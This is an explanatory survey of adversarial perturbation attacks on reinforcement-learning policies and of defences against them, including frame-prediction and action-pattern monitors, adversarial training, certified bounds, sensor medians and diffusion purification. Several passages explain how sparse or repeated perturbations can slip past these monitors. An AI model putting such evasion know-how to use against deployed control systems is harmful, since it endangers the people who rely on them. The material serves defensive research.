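A policy receives a sequence of observations, so a monitor can use earlier frames to check the current one, which it can't do with a single image. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network on a million frames per game to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions. At each step, the monitor runs the policy on both the observed and the predicted frame. It raises an alarm if the two sets of action probabilities differ by more than a threshold.

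This monitor measures how much a perturbation changes the policy's action probabilities, regardless of the perturbation's size or how many pixels it alters. A one-pixel change and a dense change should be equally easy to detect if they shift the probabilities equally. A perturbation that barely shifts them should go undetected, but it also does little harm at that step.

The test used DQN policies on five Atari games. The attacker altered half the frames under an L∞ limit of 0.003, using FGSM and two multi-step attacks. The monitor outperformed feature squeezing and two other image detectors in all five games. Its accuracy depended heavily on how well the network predicted the next frame, so it suits games and controlled settings better than a busy street.

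Lin and colleagues reported precision and recall, counting only attacks that changed the policy's action. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on how common attacks are. A monitor with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% has a precision of 99% when half the frames are attacked and 49% when 1% are. The one-pixel attack on Breakout altered about 1% of frames, so precision measured at a 50% attack rate would overstate a monitor's precision against it.

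They also didn't test a sparse attack. If the pooled attack puts a false ball on the Pong screen for several frames in a row, the network might treat it as a real ball and include it in the next prediction. The observed and predicted frames would then lead to similar actions, and the monitor might miss the attack.

Tekgul and Marchal found a weakness of this kind with dense perturbations. They rebuilt the monitor for a DQN policy playing Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and let the policy act on the predicted frame whenever the monitor raised an alarm. At ε = 0.01, FGSM reduced the score from 21 to −21 without the defence and had no effect with it. Against four attacks that add a fixed perturbation to many frames, the defended policy scored between −21 and 0.7.

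These scores reflect both detection and recovery, so they don't show how many attacks the monitor missed. One possible explanation is that a pattern present in every recent frame carries over into the prediction, as a constant offset does with the van's sensors.

FGSM has another weakness on Atari that the fixed perturbations avoid. It computes a new perturbation for all four stacked frames at each step. Tekgul and Marchal point out that the attacker must therefore rewrite frames already stored in the policy's memory. A monitor with its own copy of those frames could detect even the smallest change. The same check would catch a one-dimension attack that alters an old frame, but not one that alters only the newest.

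### Watching the actions

Tekgul and Marchal also built a monitor, AD³, that uses only the sequence of actions, not the observations. It learns how often each action follows another from 12 normal episodes and sets a threshold using another 24. During a game, it computes the KL divergence between the current pattern of actions and the normal one, and raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds the threshold over a window of steps.

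The table gives its results for FGSM at ε = 0.01, as precision and recall over ten episodes.

| Game | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Freeway | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Breakout | 0.7 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |

At a precision of 0.7, AD³ wrongly flagged about four in ten normal episodes, if the test had equal numbers of normal and attacked ones. Precision and recall were both only 0.2 in the worst case, which was one of the fixed perturbations against the DQN policy on Breakout. Tekgul and Marchal chose the monitor's settings separately for each game and policy to get the best scores, so an untuned version would probably do worse.

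AD³ can't distinguish a dense attack from a one-dimension attack if both cause the same actions. It detects an attack only when enough actions change to alter the overall pattern, and it missed some attacks on Freeway that changed only 20% to 30% of the actions in some episodes. It would probably also miss a one-pixel attack on six frames of Breakout. Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that attacking less often avoids detection, but say it also makes the attack less effective. That loss of effectiveness offers limited protection, because well-timed attacks on a few steps can still do serious damage.

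### When one altered reading is easier to detect

At the same ε, Wang and colleagues' remark is right about the pooled attack for several monitors. A human viewer is more likely to notice this attack than FGSM on a screen, and when the sensors are equally noisy, it triggers both the sensor-by-sensor check and the summed statistic far more often. The feature-squeezing results on photographs are consistent with this. The remark would be wrong about the capped attack, which makes only one of the changes FGSM makes, so its sum of squared shifts can't exceed FGSM's, whatever the noise in each sensor.

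Even for the pooled attack, the remark may not hold for the van. The server can check two of the seven readings, because it chose the current trip-length setting and can measure the time travelled with its own clock. Dense FGSM changes both readings, so comparing them with the server's records would expose the attack almost immediately, with very few false alarms. A pooled attack on the battery reading would pass this comparison. A dense attack that left those two readings unchanged would also pass, and would keep 79% of the full dense attack's gain with the example gradient.

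A monitor could run a similar check on the inputs to an Atari policy. If the normal inputs come from 8-bit images, a dense change of 0.001 produces pixel values that no 8-bit image contains, so a simple program could detect it even though a person can't. The program would also detect a capped change of 0.001 to one pixel. It would not detect the pooled attack's black and white pixels, because 0 and 1 are both valid values.

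Comparing the attacks at equal ε also favours FGSM, because the one-dimension attack is then much stronger than it needs to be to match FGSM's gain. In the van example, the attacker can match that gain of 0.047 by changing the battery reading by only 0.052, about 37% of the pooled budget. At that size, and with equal sensor noise, the summed statistic detects the two attacks almost equally often, but the sensor-by-sensor check still catches the one-dimension attack about three times as often as FGSM.

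Detection rates also don't measure how long a monitor takes to raise an alarm. A monitor that checks the current observation can block it before the policy acts. AD³ ignores the first 400 steps of a Pong game, and attacked games of Breakout sometimes ended after 112 steps. A monitor that needs several steps of evidence would also be too late to stop the one-step attack on the TORCS car.

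## Defences and the attacks they cover

A defence has to make the policy act well on altered observations or repair them before the policy receives them, because detecting an attack after the damage is done doesn't protect the policy. Most defences target small changes to every input, while others target large changes to a few. A policy that withstands FGSM may therefore still fail under the pooled one-dimension attack.

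### Training a policy under attack

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacks while it learns. For a classifier, the designer alters each training image, keeps its label, and trains the network to give that label. The network's answers do not change which images are in the training set.

The simplest version of adversarial training for a policy runs the usual attack at every time step of training. The attacker computes each perturbation from the policy's current weights, and the policy acts on the altered observation. The learning algorithm then updates the policy using the altered observation, the action and the reward.

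An attack during training affects which experience the policy gathers. If a Pong policy misses every ball under attack, it gets no experience of play after a successful return. It also loses every point whatever it does, so it can't learn from the rewards. Training against a much weaker attack avoids this problem but does little to help the policy resist stronger ones.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* reports that this simple approach made training unstable in most environments or gave little protection against strong attacks. It cites an early attempt by Behzadan and Munir, whose training raised a Pong policy's score under attack from −21 to only −5, out of a maximum of 21.

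In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) trained two networks. A Q-network learns Q-values from unaltered observations in the usual way. A "student" network plays the game and learns to copy the Q-network's preferred action. The attack alters only the observations used to train the student, so it doesn't interfere with the Q-values. The action the Q-network prefers on the original image serves as the correct label, which a policy normally lacks.

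The training attack was a single FGSM step with ε = 0.004, about one brightness level of an 8-bit image. The test attack took four smaller steps within the same limit. Each score is an average over 15 games.

| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, attacked | Student, no attack | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.00 | 0.00 | 29.33 | 27.93 |
| Bank Heist | 222.00 | 3.33 | 112.66 | 121.33 |
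| Pong | 20.20 | −20.73 | 16.73 | 15.87 |
| Boxing | 95.87 | −2.80 | 93.27 | 70.33 |
| Road Runner | 9,406.67 | 0.00 | 11,920.00 | 9,293.33 |

The student kept most of its score under attack in every game. Its normal score was lower than the DQN's in four of the five games. The loss on Bank Heist looks large, but scores there varied too much to measure it well with 15 games.

### Attacks that leave something to learn

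Fischer and colleagues used one attack strength throughout training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) argues that the right strength depends on the state. In its example, an agent must cross a narrow bridge. The agent can recover from a badly corrupted observation on open ground, but the same corruption on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible, however long the agent trains.

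The paper therefore limits the attack by the return that remains achievable. Let Q be the best achievable return from a state and action without an attack, and Q_worst the best achievable return under the worst permitted attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy that has adapted to it can still achieve at least

Q_worst + α(Q − Q_worst).

Suppose the van could achieve a return of −1 without an attack and −6 under the worst one. With α = 0.6, an attack qualifies only if the van can still achieve a return of at least −6 + 0.6 × 5 = −3. At α = 0 any permitted attack qualifies, and at α = 1 an attack qualifies only if it doesn't lower the return the van can achieve.

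The definition relies on optimal policies, which are unavailable during training, so the method substitutes a slowly updated copy of the current policy. A critic estimates the return this copy would get at each attack strength. At every step, the method tests 40 strengths, starting at an L2 length of 0.3 and multiplying by 0.75 each time, and finds the largest one that preserves enough return. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually below that value but occasionally above it, up to 0.5. The direction comes from an existing attack, here FGM_QAC, which follows the critic's gradient.

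The experiments started from a trained SAC policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and continued training for 30 million steps. Policies trained at one constant attack strength did well at about that strength but not at much weaker or stronger ones. Drawing the strength uniformly at random protected the policy over a wider range. Training with α = 0.6 produced higher returns than either alternative, both without an attack and at every attack strength tested. Values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 all worked well.

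The value of α also affects how cautious the policy is. At α = 0.6, the policy should switch to a safer action roughly when the gain in the worst case is more than 1.5 times the loss in normal conditions. The evidence comes from one robot task with three training runs per setting, so it's unclear whether 0.6 would suit other tasks.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Russo and Proutiere had treated the attack as a decision problem for the attacker. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* uses much the same setting to ask which policy is best when the attacker responds optimally. In its state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), each true state s has a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may send instead. For a fixed policy π, the value under the worst attack satisfies

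V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the inner sum runs over the possible next states s′.

In a three-state example in the same paper, the policy that is optimal without an attack earns nothing when the attacker sends a false state each time. A policy that acts at random still earns some reward, because its actions don't depend on what it observes. The paper also proves that under attack there may be no optimal policy among those that use only the current observation. Raising the value of one state can require lowering the value of another, leaving no policy that is best in every state.

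The practical method rests on a bound. The largest fall in value is at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities that any observation in B(s) can cause. Like Russo and Proutiere's bound, it becomes uninformative at γ = 0.99 once the probabilities shift by more than about 1%, but it gives a reason for training the policy to keep D small.

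The training method adds a penalty, or regulariser, for changes in the policy's output within B(s). For a policy that draws continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution of fixed spread, the penalty uses the KL divergence

½ Σ (shift in mean action ÷ standard deviation)²,

summed over the action's components. If an attack moves the mean thrust by 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the divergence is 0.125. The shift in probabilities is at most the square root of half the divergence, which is 0.25 in this case.

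The penalty needs only a set of visited states, so the policy doesn't have to fail through whole episodes to learn from an attack. But a policy that ignores its observations has a penalty of zero, so weighting the penalty too heavily would produce a useless policy. The paper reports better robustness across ten environments, and in several of them the policy also performed better without an attack.

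*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* trains an attacker against a fixed policy, then trains the policy against the fixed attacker, and repeats. This prepares the policy for attacks that, unlike a single FGSM step, plan ahead, but it requires training an attacker as well as a policy.

### What a guarantee covers

The set B(s) can have any shape but is usually an L∞ box, in which every input may change by up to ε. Some methods can prove that no observation in the box changes the policy's action. Fischer and colleagues replaced each pixel with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and calculated the interval of possible outputs at every layer. If the preferred action's lowest possible score is above every other action's highest, the action can't change anywhere in the box.

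Fischer and colleagues also trained the student network to make such proofs succeed. Averaged over the states in 15 games, the largest provable ε was between 1.1 and 2.0 brightness levels, compared with almost zero for an ordinary DQN. Because these are averages, some frames may not have had a guarantee of even one level.

The student's normal score was lower than the ordinary DQN's by 1% on Freeway, 6% on Boxing, 31% on Bank Heist and 45% on Road Runner. On Pong, the student scored 5.13, compared with 20.20 for the DQN. Part of the gap may come from the choice of weights, since the DQN used its best-scoring weights and the student used its final ones.

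A calculation for the van shows which attacks such a proof covers. Suppose the Q-values are linear in the observation, the preferred action's value is 0.05 above that of the only close alternative, and the invented gradient from earlier gives the rate at which this lead shrinks. With ε = 0.02, the dense attack reduces the lead by 0.047 and the capped attack by 0.018, so neither changes the action, and no other perturbation in the box can. The pooled attack raises the battery reading by 0.14 and reduces the lead by 0.126, which changes the action. The guarantee is still correct, because this perturbation is outside the box.

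Enlarging the box to 0.14 would cover the pooled attack, but the guarantee would have to hold even when all seven readings change by 0.14. Those changes together would close a gap of 0.329, so the preferred action would need a lead of more than six times 0.05. A guarantee for a total change of 0.14 (L1) would cover all three attacks and need a lead of only 0.126.

| Guarantee for the van | Dense | Per-dimension cap | Pooled budget |
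|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading may change by 0.02 (L∞) | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| The changes may add up to 0.14 (L1) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Any one reading may take any value (L0) | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

On Atari, a guarantee of one brightness level covers a one-level change to a single pixel, but not the one-pixel attack of Qu and colleagues, which can change a pixel by up to 255 levels.

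L0 guarantees exist for image classifiers. Ruan and colleagues look for the largest number of pixels that can take any values without changing the label. Their method checks all single pixels, then all pairs, and so on, and it can stop at any point with a lower and an upper bound on that number. The proof relies on a limit on how fast the network's output can change between the values tested. The number of groups of pixels to check grows so quickly that proofs for more than a few pixels are impractical.

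The van has few enough readings for this method, but the guarantee would often be false. A useful controller has to respond when the battery is nearly empty, and it can't use the battery reading to do so if that reading never affects its action. Training alone can't remove this weakness unless other inputs carry the same information.

### When protection moves the weakness

Training against one attack can make a policy more vulnerable to others. Gross and colleagues found that when they altered the taxi's "done" feature by 1, the probability that it would drive on forever with its second passenger was 0.19. They trained the policy for another 5,000 episodes while attacking that feature, which reduced the attack's impact to 0. Attacking any of the other features then had an impact of 1, the highest possible value.

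This retraining used the capped one-dimension attack on one fixed feature. The result shows that protecting the most vulnerable sensor isn't enough, but it comes from a single policy in a small environment. It also doesn't show whether training against every feature in turn, or against dense FGSM, would have avoided the problem.

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, looked for similar shifts on Atari by comparing ordinary policies with policies trained using the SA-MDP regulariser and an L∞ limit of 1/255. She set each pixel's brightness to zero in turn, found the action the policy would then take, and measured how much lower that action's Q-value was than the original action's, both on the unchanged image. The resulting map shows the pixels where a single large change does the most damage.

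Korkmaz measured how concentrated each map was by dividing its L1 norm by its L2 norm. If n pixels were equally sensitive and the rest had no effect, this ratio would be the square root of n. Squaring the ratio therefore gives an equivalent number of sensitive pixels, out of 7,056.

| Game | Ratio, ordinary policy | Equivalent pixels | Ratio, robust training | Equivalent pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
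| Freeway | 53.7 | 2,887 | 20.5 | 419 |
| Bank Heist | 38.4 | 1,475 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Road Runner | 33.1 | 1,099 | 11.3 | 128 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2,480 | 1.95 | 4 |

Robust training concentrated the policies' sensitivity in far fewer pixels. In some games it also moved the sensitive pixels. In Road Runner they moved from several rows in a part of the screen the player can't reach to a single column elsewhere. In Freeway they formed a regular grid unrelated to the player's path. In Bank Heist the pattern stayed similar.

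These ratios don't establish that the robust policies were easier to fool with one pixel, because they don't depend on the overall size of the effect, and total sensitivity may have fallen. But a policy with four important pixels is vulnerable to a sparse attack if changing one of them does serious harm, and training with an L∞ limit of 1/255 doesn't penalise that weakness.

Korkmaz also used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find perturbations that changed the robust policies' actions while staying below 1/255 per pixel. A correct robustness proof for a frame would rule out such a change, so the guarantee probably didn't hold for those frames. The perturbations against the robust policies had smoother, broader patterns than those against the ordinary ones.

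### Limiting or outvoting a bad reading

Simple filters can reduce the damage from a large change to one input. But clipping each reading to its valid range, like a range check, doesn't stop false readings within that range, such as a battery reading of 0.64 instead of 0.50.

A rate limit helps more. If the controller accepts a change of at most 0.02 per step in the battery reading, the pooled attack's jump of 0.14 has the same effect at the first step as the capped attack. But if the attacker keeps sending 0.64, the accepted reading reaches that value in seven steps. The limit also delays the controller's response to any real change faster than 0.02 per step.

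A median over the last three readings removes a false value that lasts for one step but lets it through if it is repeated. Similarly, a median filter on an image can't remove a clump of false pixels that fills most of the neighbourhood.

Extra sensors avoid these delays. Suppose the van has three battery sensors, all reading 0.50, and uses their median. Changing one of them to 0.64 leaves the median at 0.50. The dense attack raises all three to 0.52, so the median also rises to 0.52. An attacker with a pooled budget can move the median by changing two sensors. With nine inputs instead of seven, the total budget at ε = 0.02 is 0.18, enough to raise two battery sensors by 0.09 each and bring the median to 0.59. The median of three sensors therefore protects against a change of any size to one sensor, but not against changes to two or more.

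### Secure state estimation

Control theory has a more general form of this idea, called secure state estimation. It reconstructs the true state of a linear system from several time steps of sensor readings, even when an attacker has replaced some of them with arbitrary values. The controller knows how the system behaves but not which sensors the attacker has compromised.

Secure state estimation depends on observability, meaning that the sensor readings over time are enough to determine the state. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) explains that, without noise, the state can be recovered exactly despite k corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2k sensors are removed.

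When at most k of p sensors are false, the state can still be recovered if any p − 2k sensors are enough to determine it. The condition subtracts 2k because the false sensors could support a false state. Suppose two states could each explain the readings with at most k false sensors. At least p − 2k sensors must then agree with both states, and since those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

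*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) points out that no method can guarantee recovery once half or more of the sensors are false. With seven sensors, recovery can be guaranteed for up to three false ones only if each sensor can determine the whole state on its own. The van is far from meeting that condition. If its only battery sensor is false, the other readings don't reveal the exact charge. With three battery sensors, one is left after any two are removed, so the charge can be recovered when one sensor is false.

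Recovering the state also identifies the attack, because the controller can compare the recovered state with each reading. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) proves that the two problems can be solved under the same conditions in linear systems, even when the attacker also alters the control signals. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) shows that engineers can design the estimator separately and combine it with any standard controller that acts on the state.

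These guarantees cover both one-dimension attacks, whatever the size of the change, provided that enough sensors remain. They don't cover dense FGSM, which changes every reading and so breaks the assumption that most are true. They also don't carry over directly to neural policies in nonlinear environments, and even the van is nonlinear, because its engine switches on at a threshold.

### Diffusion models and changes of meaning

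For images, some recent defences use a diffusion model to try to reconstruct the true observation. The model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. It can also use the recent frames to turn an altered frame into a plausible clean one. DMBP adds this step to an existing policy, while DP-DQN combines it with a policy trained to be pessimistic.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that these defences work well against norm-limited attacks but argued that this reflects a weakness in the attacks. Even changing every pixel of a street scene by 15/255 leaves its content intact, with the pedestrians where they were, so the diffusion model can remove the noise.

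The paper's own attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to generate a false but realistic frame, steering the model towards images that lead the policy to a bad action. The SHIFT-O version follows the true history and might remove a pedestrian from a car's view. SHIFT-I follows the false history that the policy has already seen and might make it look as if the car has already passed the crossing. The table shows the results for DP-DQN on Freeway, where an ordinary DQN scores 34.1 without an attack.

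| Attack | Score | Steps with a changed action |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PGD, ε = 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| Lowering the best action's score, ε = 15/255 | 29.4 | 7.3% |
| Rotating the image by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Raising ε fifteenfold lowered the score under PGD by only one point. The defence itself may therefore cause much of the gap between 30.0 and 34.1, although only DP-DQN's score without an attack could confirm this.

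The defences still gave some protection against SHIFT. When SHIFT-O attacked at every step on Freeway, the ordinary DQN scored 1.2, a policy trained with the SA-MDP regulariser scored 19.4, and DMBP scored 22.0. On Pong, however, SHIFT-I reduced every defended policy to −20.6 or lower. Sun and colleagues assume a powerful attacker who knows the policy and its defence, sees the true state and can collect data from a clean copy of the environment.

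All the norm-limited attacks in this comparison used L∞ limits, so the results don't show how diffusion models handle a few large pixel changes. Huang and colleagues' pooled attack added a false ball to Pong, which changes the meaning of the image without replacing the whole frame. A diffusion model might remove the extra ball because earlier frames don't contain it, but a ball repeated over many frames could mislead both the diffusion model and a monitor that predicts frames.
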